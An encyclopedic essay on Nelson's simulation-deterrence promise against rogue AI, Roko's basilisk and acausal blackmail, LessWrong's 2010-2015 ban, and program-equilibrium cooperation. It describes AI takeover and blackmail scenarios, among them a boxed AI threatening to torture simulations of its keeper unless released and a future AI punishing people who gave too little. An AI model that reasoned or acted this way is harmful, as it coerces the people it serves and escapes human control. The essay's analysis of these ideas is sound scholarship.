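Nelson imagines two ways 2040 could go. In one, people build a friendly AI, a superintelligence that reliably protects human interests. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some number, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. The question is whether you can do anything in 2007 to stop the rogue AI if nothing you do then can change which of these happens.

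Nelson's answer is a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, in about 2050 you will ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. The copy will run until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it attacks, you will switch it off before it finds C. If it holds back and looks for C harmlessly, you will let it finish. The real rogue AI will know about your promise because it will have read the internet, and it won't be able to tell reliably whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

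The philosopher Adam Elga had published a human version of this in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to attack the Earth when he learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, in surroundings that look the same, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender because he might be the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) guessed that Elga would not give in. Nelson also admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever act on such an argument, but his proposal depends on whether an AI might.

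Nelson also worked out how much doubt the AI would need. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build a rogue one by mistake, but nobody can tell in advance who is competent, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will run Bob's rogue AI in a simulation and cut off its reward unless it leaves people reasonably free. Suppose the rogue AI values taking over the world without regard for people at 1, and taking over but sparing them at 0.999. If it has probability s of being in Alice's simulation, the first option has an expected value of 1 − s, and the second is worth 0.999 either way. It does better to spare people whenever s is above 0.001.

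Nelson applied this to a version of AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers computable explanations of what it observes, and halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of length. A factor of 1,000 is about ten bits, so AIXI would spare people if the explanation with the simulation was at most about ten bits longer than the one without. Nelson thought the two would be very similar, because they differ only in who won the toss and in how to locate the AI within the world. For AIXI to spare people, it must also be able to predict what Alice's AI will do. The version Nelson used treats anything it cannot compute as a future with no reward, so if it could not make this prediction, it would expect no reward in the simulation and would attack.

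The promise could deter even an AI that follows CDT, because if the AI is in the simulation, its restraint causes its reward in the ordinary way. The humans have a harder problem, because once they have a friendly AI, the danger is over and they gain nothing by simulating rogue ones. Like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, they have to keep their promise after they have already received the benefit. A rogue AI that expects them to break it has no reason to hold back.

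Nelson tried to limit how much people would have to give up. Under his Open Promise, people would ask the friendly AI, once it existed, to find the most useful promise they could have made beforehand, and would then keep it as if they had made it. The promise should use no more than about 0.001% of their resources and involve nothing they considered blatantly unethical, which might rule out hurting simulated minds. It should also improve humanity's prospects by at least 0.001%, for example by reducing the chance of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

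### Why a rogue AI might ignore it

Nelson presented the idea as a possible last line of defence. *Things that could go wrong* (Nelson, 2007) lists six ways it could fail, four of which involve an AI that never takes the simulation seriously. The AI might destroy the world before thinking about the question, or its reasoning might be faulty. Its programmers, sure that their own world is real, might have built in the assumption that the AI's world is real too. An AI that evolved might have acquired the same assumption because it was useful. Nelson calls all four AIs irrational, because AIs in this position would on average achieve more of their goals if they allowed for the possibility of a simulation.

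The other two failures can happen even if the AI is rational. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. The number C was a convenient goal because a simulated AI can calculate it as well as a real one, and because the calculation can be finished. An AI that wants to make as many real paperclips as possible can't make any from inside a simulation, so it can ignore the possibility that it is in one and attack.

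An AI might also change the odds by making many copies of itself. If the real rogue AI filled the world with copies that had the same experiences as the original, an AI with those experiences would probably be one of these copies rather than the one in Alice's simulation, and the threat would be much weaker. Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute, pointed out in a comment on *Things that could go wrong* that the AI might find some other kind of simulation more likely than the one Nelson described. He also doubted that people could commit themselves to running the simulations after they had succeeded, and noted that a small chance of an infinite payoff in the real world could outweigh any finite reward for restraint.

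The essayist Gwern Branwen objected by email that a rogue AI could run an enormous calculation to find out whether its world had limited computing power, and the people simulating it might be unable to supply the power or fake the result. LessWrong users later added that there are too many possible rogue AIs to simulate them all. One reply was that a random sample would do, if it was large enough for each AI to think it might be included. Even so, the more kinds of goal a rogue AI might have, the smaller the chance that anyone will simulate a particular AI.

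Another objection on LessWrong was that the rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. People who later simulated it would find that it had already done so, and the threat would be useless. But the modification would not protect the AI if they were willing to switch it off anyway. On Nelson's figures, an AI that cannot understand the threat still gets only 1 − s on average, which is less than 0.999 if s is above 0.001. The outcome depends on which side treats the other's policy as fixed, which neither TDT nor UDT settled.

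Nelson concluded that the plan would probably fail but was worth trying, given the stakes. A later paper, *Message to Any Future AI*, includes it as "Rolf Nelson's attack". A LessWrong commenter turned the plan into a form of counterfactual mugging, in which the rogue AI gives up a small part of its world because a friendly AI would have done the same for it had history gone differently. An updateless AI might accept this deal even if it knew it was not in a simulation. Writers in the 2020s developed the idea into a possible bargain for human survival.

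### Coherent extrapolated volition

Nelson used humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the measure of how much good a promise would do. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act on the wishes that agreed. He did not want programmers to write their own values into a machine that would shape the whole future, because people disagree about morality and have often been wrong about it.

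Yudkowsky soon called CEV obsolete, but people at the Singularity Institute and on LessWrong still discussed it in 2010 as a plan for a friendly AI. It specified only a procedure for finding out what to do, so nobody could list in advance what an AI following it would do. Roko suggested that such an AI might do something terrible.

By then others had reversed Nelson's idea, so that the AI made the threat. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who wrote for LessWrong, described an AI locked in a box that threatens to simulate its keeper many times and torture the simulations unless he lets it out. The keeper has to wonder whether he is one of the simulations. In March Armstrong wrote about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of TDT. Unlike the boxed AI's threat, Roko's argument did not need the target to doubt whether he was real.

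### What Roko argued

On 22 July 2010 Roko posted about the burden on altruists who believe that the Singularity Institute's work matters more than anything else and feel that they should give it everything they have. Some of its donors had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he posted *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. Articles on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, and on RationalWiki, whose editors are hostile to LessWrong, reproduce its central passage.

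1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that follows CEV and controls the future.
2. This AI would want people to have built it as early and as surely as possible, since about 150,000 people die every day and humanity might destroy itself first.
3. Some people who know about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, would give more money to reduce them if they expected punishment for giving too little.
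4. These people can predict the AI's policy well enough for their choices to depend on it.
5. The AI follows an acausal decision theory, so it would carry out a policy of punishment even though the donors had already made their choices.
6. The AI would accept the suffering of a few people for the sake of a greater benefit to everyone else.
7. So the AI may punish people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them.

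People who had never heard of existential risks would enjoy a world of plenty, while many of those who had tried to help, perhaps the less generous half, would live in hell. A donor might respond by giving more, but Roko thought this reasoning made the AI even more likely to punish her, because it showed that threats worked on her. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian". A commenter compared the idea to David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT*, in which an image called a basilisk kills people who see it. By early 2011, forum users were calling the idea Roko's basilisk.

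The Alignment Forum's article explains the acausal step with two agents. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. Alice has Bob's source code, so she knows this before he exists, and if she is sure that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. If Bob follows CDT, the threat fails because he will see that punishing Alice cannot change what she did, and Alice can read in his code that he will not punish her. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he may instead reason that Alice's decision depended on a copy of his code that she was running in her head.

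Roko proposed the "quantum billionaire trick" as a way out for donors. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If you buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving any winnings to AI research, in some branch you win and give away a fortune. Roko suggested that this would count as keeping your side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure", according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*.

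### An argument against building the AI

Roko offered the scenario as an objection to the Singularity Institute's plans. He argued that nobody should build an AI that followed CEV if CEV could lead it to torture the people who had helped create it. He wrote in the comments that the institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

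Many later accounts reverse this. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Roko asked what we should do if we are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming, given that it might punish us forever if we do not help to create it. The introduction to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* presents the idea as a suggestion that people should accept certain beliefs about AI or pay for its development, although the same article later includes Roko's comment about replacing CEV. Someone who claims that a design would lead to torture is usually recommending a different design rather than obedience to it.

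The mistake is understandable, since the post did contain advice for worried donors, and the lottery ticket was a cheap way to meet the AI's demand. It also matters a good deal to LessWrong's reputation, because using threats of hell to raise money is a much more serious charge than hosting a bad argument against a research plan. The ban Yudkowsky imposed after deleting the post kept members from correcting the mistake on the forum.

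### Would the AI carry out the threat?

The most common objection is that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone, because the donors have already made their choices and torturing them would use up resources. Yudkowsky called this "the most blatant obstacle" in a 2014 Reddit comment, which the Alignment Forum's article reproduces. The objection is decisive if the AI follows CDT. But Yudkowsky pointed out that most arguments against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also count against this objection. An updateless AI could punish people for the same reason that it pays Omega after the coin lands tails.

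To see what the policy would have to achieve, let b be the AI's gain if a particular person gives in, and c the cost of punishing her if she does not. Let q be the probability that she gives in if the AI's real policy is to punish people who refuse. Let r be the probability that she gives in anyway, out of a mistaken fear, if its real policy is to leave them alone. The punishing policy is worth q × b − (1 − q) × c and the lenient one is worth r × b, so an updateless AI has a reason to punish only if

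(q − r) × b > (1 − q) × c

An AI that follows CDT treats the person's choice as already made, so the left-hand side is zero for that AI. For an updateless AI, q − r is the amount by which its actual policy changes her chance of giving in. If q and r are both 5%, some people will pay, but the AI would collect the same money without punishing anyone. Yudkowsky made this point when he argued that an AI that could influence you at all would prefer to bluff, so that you believed the threat but it didn't have to use resources to carry it out.

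The policy can make a difference only if the person's beliefs track what the AI will really do, and Roko's argument is weakest here. In Newcomb's problem a powerful being predicts a human, but in Roko's scenario a human has to predict a superintelligence that nobody has designed. Alice could predict Bob because she had his source code. Someone who has read a forum post has only a description of what an AI might do, and she would have read the same description whether or not the AI was going to punish her. Roko suggested that people who had thought about the argument were better placed to simulate the AI, but thinking about it gives them no information about code that has yet to be written. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

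A defender of Roko could answer that a rough prediction may be enough. Yudkowsky had argued that CDT goes wrong even when others can guess your decisions only slightly better than chance. If the AI loses a hundredth as much by punishing someone as it gains when she gives in, and q is 5%, then q − r needs to be only about 0.95 percentage points. Perhaps people who reason carefully about what a rational AI would do can manage that. But Roko did not identify what would make their guesses better than chance, and if they are no better, punishment is not worth carrying out, however little the AI loses by it.

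### Would people give in?

The AI also gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse regardless. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. He later wrote that "rational agents ignore blackmail threats" under the decision theories he had helped to develop (the passage appears in *Roko's basilisk*).

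Yudkowsky conceded in his own 2010 reply that nobody had proved that TDT agents would resist blackmail, and later work on decision theory addressed the general problem of resisting threats. According to the Alignment Forum's article, nobody has formally shown that theories of this family do give in to blackmail either. The objection also assumes that people behave like ideal agents. Roko was writing about anxious and conscientious donors, and he reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had had nightmares about the idea. A frightened person might well donate, but that would give the AI a motive to punish other people only if her fear depended on the AI's real policy, and a fear that comes from a forum post does not.

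Nelson's proposal faces a similar objection, since a rogue AI that ignores threats would ignore his. But a superintelligence can predict people much more easily than they can predict it, and a rogue AI that had read the internet might judge whether humans would keep their word. Nelson also promises to reward the copy by letting it finish its calculation. Because the copy would not exist unless humans ran it, this looks more like an offer than a threat, and an agent that rejects blackmail could still accept it.

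### What would the AI want?

Even if punishment could influence people, an AI that followed CEV would use it only if its values favored doing so. Roko treated such an AI as a utilitarian that adds up everyone's welfare and accepts any sacrifice that increases the total. But CEV is supposed to give people what they would want on reflection, and most people do not want anyone to torture charity donors for giving too little. Yudkowsky considered it obvious that no AI based on CEV would do this. An AI with humane values would also count the victims' suffering as part of c, so c would not be small.

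Nobody had specified CEV precisely enough to prove what it would lead to, so Roko could say that his suspicion had not been refuted. But he gave little reason to think that humanity's considered wishes would be so harsh. Yudkowsky added that if he had expected a particular design to torture people, he would have built a different AI. Roko had recommended something similar, so the two disagreed mainly about whether CEV needed a remedy.

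Roko's argument also assumes that a threat would help get the AI built. The commenter who mentioned the mob with pitchforks thought it would do the opposite. If people who learned of the threat tried to stop the project, b would be negative, and the AI would do better to have a reputation for mercy.

Finally, other AIs might make the opposite demand. A LessWrong commenter imagined two possible AIs that hate each other, each of which tortures anyone who helped the other. A future civilisation might also reward people for having resisted threats. Roko could partly answer this objection, because real people hoped to build the particular AI he described, which made it more likely than an arbitrary rival. But someone who wants to avoid punishment from any source has to weigh all these possibilities, and nobody has shown that giving money to one research institute is the safest choice.

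### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should try to believe in God even if you think he probably doesn't exist, because belief requires only a finite sacrifice and brings an infinite reward if he does. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the basilisk as a futurist version of this wager. The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the similarity in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), treating thought experiments about superintelligence as a kind of implicit religion, in which secular commitments take a religious form.

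The comparison with Pascal's wager fits the popular version of the basilisk well. According to both arguments, you should change how you live because a powerful being might judge you later, and the size of the punishment is supposed to make up for doubts about whether it will happen. The standard objection to Pascal, that a different god might punish you for worshipping the wrong one, has the same form as the objection about rival AIs.

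The comparison with Pascal's wager fits Roko's own argument less well. Pascal recommended belief, while Roko wanted people to change their plans. People can also decline to build an AI, whereas God, if he exists, does not depend on anyone's efforts. Nor did Roko rely on a negligible probability. When he later wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, he put the risk to himself at about 1 in 500.

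The two also differ in why the punishment would happen. In Pascal's wager, the fate of unbelievers does not depend on whether the prospect of punishment persuades anyone. Roko's AI would punish people only because the policy of punishing them changes what they do, so it has no reason to punish anyone if nobody would yield to it or nobody can predict it. A person who would refuse the AI under any circumstances therefore removes its motive for threatening her, whereas refusing Pascal's bet does not reduce whatever risk there was.

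### What a working version would need

Roko's argument has no logical flaw that would rule out every threat from the future. Such a threat is at least conceivable in the case of Alice and Bob, where she has his code and he follows a suitable decision theory. To turn this into a danger for real people, someone would have to describe an AI that is likely to exist and whose values permit the punishment. The threatened person would need to know enough about how the AI makes decisions to tell a real threat from a bluff, and be someone who gives in to real ones. There would also have to be a reason to fear this AI more than others that might punish her for obeying it.

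Nobody appears to have published an argument that meets these conditions. That is weaker evidence against such an argument than it would be for most ideas, because people who took the danger seriously had a reason to keep a working version to themselves. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around the ones he had already explained. He also said that Roko's original version had never seemed right to him, and that he had deleted the post because some unknown variant might work. But even an unpublished argument would have to meet the requirement to predict the AI. A person would need reliable knowledge of how a particular superintelligence will decide, and in 2010 no superintelligence existed.

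## The deleted post and the ban on LessWrong, 2010 to 2015

Roko's post stayed on LessWrong for only a few hours. Yudkowsky replied with a comment, partly in capital letters, that called Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out its threats. In the comment, which the Alignment Forum's article preserves, he said he was banning the post because it might give people horrible nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a reason to follow through on blackmail, though he doubted that people knew enough to cause the second.

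According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all discussion of it within four hours. He left a notice claiming that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would justify removing it even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case". He asked members to drop the topic and said he would ban any comments on it. Members could still discuss the ban itself, and did so at length. A newcomer could therefore learn that LessWrong had a forbidden idea, but not what the idea was or how other members had answered it.

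Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. When he came back briefly on 9 December 2010, he regretted the post and wished he had never followed the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, since that had led him to the rest. He still thought the danger could be real, as his estimate of 1 in 500 shows.

For some months members called it "the Forbidden Post". The user jimrandomh had compared it to Langford's "BLIT", and another user, cousin_it, used the name "Roko's basilisk" in February 2011.

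### What kind of hazard?

In his 2011 typology of information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined one as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The design of a dangerous weapon is an example. On LessWrong the term also came to cover ideas that may harm whoever learns them, whether or not they are true.

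One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for the ban concerned an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. A correct argument that thinking about a future AI could make you its target would be such a hazard. Yudkowsky thought Roko's argument failed, but he was guarding against a variant that someone might get to work. His other reason was the distress, a more ordinary harm that did not depend on decision theory, because a false idea can cause nightmares as easily as a true one.

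When Yudkowsky explained the deletion on Reddit in 2014, he mainly argued that the idea had no potential benefit. He said that such ideas could only hurt people who knew about them, so he didn't need to work out how plausible they were before removing them. He compared posting the argument to the actions of the villains in Langford's story, who spray the basilisk on walls for strangers to see. A LessWrong commenter had earlier argued in terms of expected value that thinking about the idea would probably change nothing, but had a tiny chance of doing tremendous harm and no chance of doing comparable good.

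An argument like this can be made against discussing almost any frightening but far-fetched idea. Another commenter said he discounted attempts to draw his attention to very unlikely disasters, and thought a power struggle on the forum was far more likely than the idea to affect anyone's life. A third worried that people would get into the habit of refusing to think about something because somebody had called it dangerous. He dropped his objection to the deletion when he learned that the post had already hurt people, which suggests that the distress it caused was the stronger of Yudkowsky's reasons for deleting it.

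The claim that the post had no possible benefit is also doubtful. Roko was objecting to a plan for a superintelligent AI, and if some version of his objection worked, the people making the plan needed to know. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He wrote on the forum that two or three people working on such an AI's code, himself included, would one day have to think about the problem, but that nobody else had a legitimate reason to.

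Everyone else then had to rely on Yudkowsky's judgement. Members argued about this in December 2010 in the comments on *Best career models for doing research?*. One pointed out that a thorough public discussion could not settle whether the idea was dangerous, because anyone who understood the reasons would already have learned the idea. Another trusted Yudkowsky's honesty but thought he might be mistaken and that the members as a group could catch his mistakes. The first replied that Yudkowsky had banned only one post, so people were worrying too much about his mistakes. On a different thread, *Todays xkcd*, a user thanked Roko because the basilisk had helped him notice how completely he had stopped doubting people who seemed competent enough.

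### A threat to raise existential risk

One member tried to deter Yudkowsky from deleting anything more. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel (2010) explained that seven weeks earlier he had precommitted to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever a moderator censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky had now deleted something, and waitingforgodel claimed to have carried out his threat 20 minutes later. His method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, to promote a law that he expected conservatives to like and thought would make the first superintelligent AI less likely to be friendly. He was also writing software to detect deletions, and planned a website that would republish whatever the moderators removed.

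One commenter calculated that 0.0001% of the world's population was about 6,790 people, so by waitingforgodel's own figures he had killed that many, on average, because someone had deleted a blog post. Others added that the figure would be far higher if it included everyone who might live in the future. Another commenter thought that a few emails to a blogger would change the risk by at most 10⁻¹⁵, a billionth of what waitingforgodel claimed.

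He had set his threat at 0.0001% to cancel out the benefit he believed Yudkowsky saw in censorship. When someone asked for a source, he checked his copies of the deleted discussion and found that another commenter, not Yudkowsky, had been trying to estimate the effect on existential risk.

Yudkowsky did not give in. He invited anyone who still sided with waitingforgodel to find another site, and moderators went on removing discussion of the basilisk for years. When someone suggested blocking waitingforgodel from the site, another user objected that this would encourage trolls. The right policy, that user argued, was to ignore such people now so that others would not copy them, as Yudkowsky had recommended doing with superintelligent blackmailers.

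The target of an acausal threat has to infer it, but waitingforgodel announced his openly. His position was closer to that of the nation in Kavka's Special Deterrent Situation, because once deterrence had failed, he could keep his word only by damaging something he said he cared about. He maintained that the policy reduced existential risk overall, because censorship on LessWrong was so harmful that deterring it was worth the damage. But this could be true only if the threat changed what Yudkowsky did, and a commenter told waitingforgodel that his calculation looked even worse now that it plainly had not. Each man treated his own policy as fixed and expected the other to adjust, and waitingforgodel admitted that they had reached an impasse.

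waitingforgodel denied that this was blackmail. He argued that he was only adding a rule of his own, just as the law may fine you $100 for driving without a seat belt and a moderator may ban you for posting forbidden material. Commenters replied that a fine is roughly proportionate to the offence and falls on the offender, whereas his punishment fell on the whole world. They added that legislators have recognised authority and answer to voters, and that a forum's moderators can lose members to another site, but that nobody could hold him to account.

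These are differences in fairness and legitimacy, and it is hard to see how to write them into a decision theory. The advice to accept good trades and ignore blackmail requires a way to tell the two apart. In the careers thread, a contributor wrote that he did not know how to formally distinguish blackmail from other bargaining, although the flaw he remembered finding in Roko's argument depended on that distinction. Another suspected that people were looking for a definition that would make it rational to resist all blackmail, and feared that the universe was "not so accomodating".

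### RationalWiki, Slate and the end of the ban

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage on the affair to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor wrote that the idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to delete every mention of it to protect people's sanity, and that LessWrong's members "really do believe that". The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. RationalWiki then started getting emails from LessWrong readers who were upset by the idea and had nowhere else to discuss it, so its editors wrote a separate article that included advice for them. That article was the main public source on the affair for several years, but it was wrong about what Roko had argued for.

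About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit. RationalWiki's editors complain that he kept telling people there that their arguments were flawed without explaining why. He was following a principle he later set out, that experts on information hazards should not even explain why a dangerous proposal fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. Outsiders cannot tell an expert who follows this rule from someone who has no answer.

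On 17 July 2014 the magazine Slate published David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. In the passages that the Alignment Forum's article reproduces, Auerbach wrote that the basilisk could threaten only people who accepted the theories behind it, and that at least some members of LessWrong did. He also wrote that thinking about such a trade made it more likely to happen for anyone committed to timeless decision theory. This leaves out a step, because the person would also have to give in to threats, and Yudkowsky denied that the theory required this. But Auerbach was fairer about the ban than many later writers, because he claimed only that Yudkowsky considered the idea dangerous, not that he expected the basilisk to exist.

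Yudkowsky published his account on Reddit the following month. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had immediately posted it on the public internet. He also regretted not making clear that he didn't think Roko was right. He was less apologetic about the deletion, which he presented as the obvious procedure for a possible information hazard. Elsewhere, according to RationalWiki, he called removing the post "a huge mistake". The two judgements are compatible if he meant that the rule was sound but had turned out badly in this case.

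The ban officially ended in October 2015. Rob Bensinger announced in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that it was no longer in effect and that members could refer people to a new page on the forum's wiki, though moderators might still delete particularly poor discussions. Bensinger blamed the ban for much of the mythology about LessWrong, since for years its members had little chance to explain what they thought.

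He also argued that Yudkowsky's behaviour made little sense whether or not Roko's argument could be repaired. If someone might have been able to repair it, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, the long ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

### How many people did it frighten?

Roko reported the first case, the person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares. In a comment on waitingforgodel's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of at least two reports of severe torment in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or strong tendencies towards it, and compared Roko's post to a video that triggers epileptic fits. He added in the same thread that when he deleted the post, he had not known it could do immediate damage to unusually vulnerable readers. This is hard to reconcile with his July notice, which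 gave psychological damage as sufficient grounds for the deletion. Perhaps he knew about the nightmares then but not about the more serious cases.

At least five people in that thread wrote that they regretted learning the idea, and about as many had read it and found it silly or harmless. One of those who regretted it had not taken the post seriously at first. This user described "severe mental trauma" that came later, after learning that Yudkowsky had censored the post and that other members thought it important. The user also blamed isolation and a long history of anxiety and depression. In this case the ban caused some of the harm it was supposed to prevent. It also made the objections to Roko's argument harder to find, which mattered most to readers who were already worried.

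The only figures come from a 2016 survey, reported in RationalWiki's article, that asked people connected with LessWrong whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt some | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt some, but as someone who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt any | 1,275 | 79.4% |

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for readers in general. "Any sort of anxiety" also covers anything from a moment's unease to months of distress. The survey makes it hard to claim that only two or three people were ever troubled. But it doesn't support later stories about readers having nervous breakdowns, which seem to have come from a rumour.

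Several people told RationalWiki's editors that the basilisk upset them even though they thought it was silly, so being anxious about it did not always mean believing it. Gwern Branwen reported that only a few LessWrong users seemed to take it very seriously. Roko did, and another user wrote under waitingforgodel's post that there was a "non-negligible probability" of being tortured for knowing about it.

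RationalWiki's article goes further, describing commenters on the original post who found the reasoning so compelling that they expected the AI to punish them for having read it. But it also recommends those comments to anxious readers because they contain so many refutations. The post may well have drawn both kinds of comment. Bensinger and the Alignment Forum's article both say that most users rejected the argument, and the article adds that nobody who claims otherwise has offered any evidence apart from the moderators' behaviour. The ban is poor evidence of what the forum's members believed, since one man imposed it.

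### "A genuinely dangerous thought"

Many accounts of what Yudkowsky believed rest on one sentence from his July comment: "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought." He added that he was disheartened that people could be clever enough to do that and still not keep quiet. The plainest reading is that he thought Roko had come up with such a thought. Yudkowsky later said that he considered Roko's scenario obviously wrong, but had immediately generalised from it to all its possible variants and found that whole class dangerous.

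Earlier comments suggest that he did not invent this in 2014 to save face. In the December 2010 careers thread, he apparently wrote that Roko's original post "was, in fact, wrong", because a correctly programmed friendly AI would not be a threat. He also wrote under waitingforgodel's post that the existence of this class of basilisks had been obvious to him since about 2004 or 2005, long before Roko's version.

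His tone changed, and the record suggests that he became less worried over time. In that reply, he expected to have to check one day whether the idea had done any damage and try to repair it. In 2014 he wrote that, as far as he knew, it had never hurt anyone in the way Roko described and did not work. On the whole, he seems to have thought that Roko had blundered into a dangerous area without finding anything that worked there.

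### Did the ban spread the idea?

Writers on all sides of the affair describe the basilisk as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. The effect is named after Barbra Streisand, who made a photograph of her house famous by suing over it.

The strongest evidence that the ban drew attention to the post is how the story spread. RationalWiki's first passage about it covered the deletion and did not describe Roko's argument at all. Its editors wrote their longer article because the ban had left worried readers with nowhere else to go, and journalists took up the story largely because people at LessWrong were reluctant to talk about it. Without the ban, the post might have been ignored like other strange posts. RationalWiki's editors, who have no wish to flatter LessWrong, note that members often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's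 ideas, and that other members downvoted and ignored nearly all of them.

The name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google only in late 2012, more than two years after Yudkowsky deleted the post. The idea also had appeal apart from the deletion and ban, since a story about a machine that tortures people for having heard of it is easy to retell and makes a good prank. Nobody can say how far it would have spread if Yudkowsky had done nothing.

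A commenter on Bensinger's post argued that people hear about censorship only when it fails, so even if it succeeded 99% of the time, they would remember only the failures. He gave the example of Reddit, where moderators can remove a comment without notifying its author, who still sees it in place. He said a bot on the site's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another user replied that a reasonably alert person would notice if nobody ever answered their comments.

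The commenter is right that we can't infer from famous failures how often suppression fails. But the narrower claim that the ban spread Roko's idea doesn't depend on that rate, because the evidence for it is the chain of events from the deletion to the press coverage. The commenter's own explanation also supports the claim. He thought people notice a removal when it is large and many of them have already seen the material, and Yudkowsky deleted a whole discussion by a well-known member after shouting at him in public.

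The ban had some success. Several members wrote that they had decided not to look for the post, and one was pleased to have missed it. A quieter deletion, with a private message to Roko, might have protected these people without making the post famous, although members who had read it would still have asked where it had gone. Bostrom's typology suggests leaving the post alone, since in many cases "the best response is no response". More people would then have read it, but they would have found the objections directly underneath.

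## Cooperation by proof and functional decision theory, 2012 to 2018

During the ban, researchers at MIRI worked on technical questions that timeless and updateless decision theory had left open. Neither theory gave an agent a way to tell whose decisions depended on its own, and nobody had proved that agents using them would resist blackmail. One line of research began with programs that can predict each other's actions by reading each other's code.

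### Programs that read each other

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this fact to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two programmers must each decide whether to share some disk space, and each would like the other to share while keeping their own space private. Instead of choosing directly, each submits a program that can read the other's before it picks a move. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both cooperate.

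Both programs cooperate, so each programmer gets $5 under the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma. A programmer who submits anything else gets at most $1, because the opponent's program detects the difference and defects. Neither programmer can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game, in which each player picks a move.

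*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to earlier papers from 1984 and 1988. But Tennenholtz also proved that, in games with any number of players, programs of this type can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. Each program plays its part in the agreed outcome unless someone has submitted a different program, in which case it joins the others in punishing that program's player. The theorem therefore allows lopsided bargains as well as fair ones and gives no way to choose between them.

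A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The program you submit affects what your opponent's program does, because that program reads yours. Cooperation here requires visible code and a way to commit to it, but not an acausal theory.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one programmer adds a comment to the file, or writes the same rule in another programming language, the two programs defect. A population of such programs would split into groups that could not cooperate with one another. Each program could instead simulate the other and copy its move, but if both do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program reaches an answer.

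### FairBot and Löb's theorem

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, a group that included Yudkowsky developed a program that proves things about its opponent instead of simulating it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

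The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so they can use these axioms to prove facts about what a program will do. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

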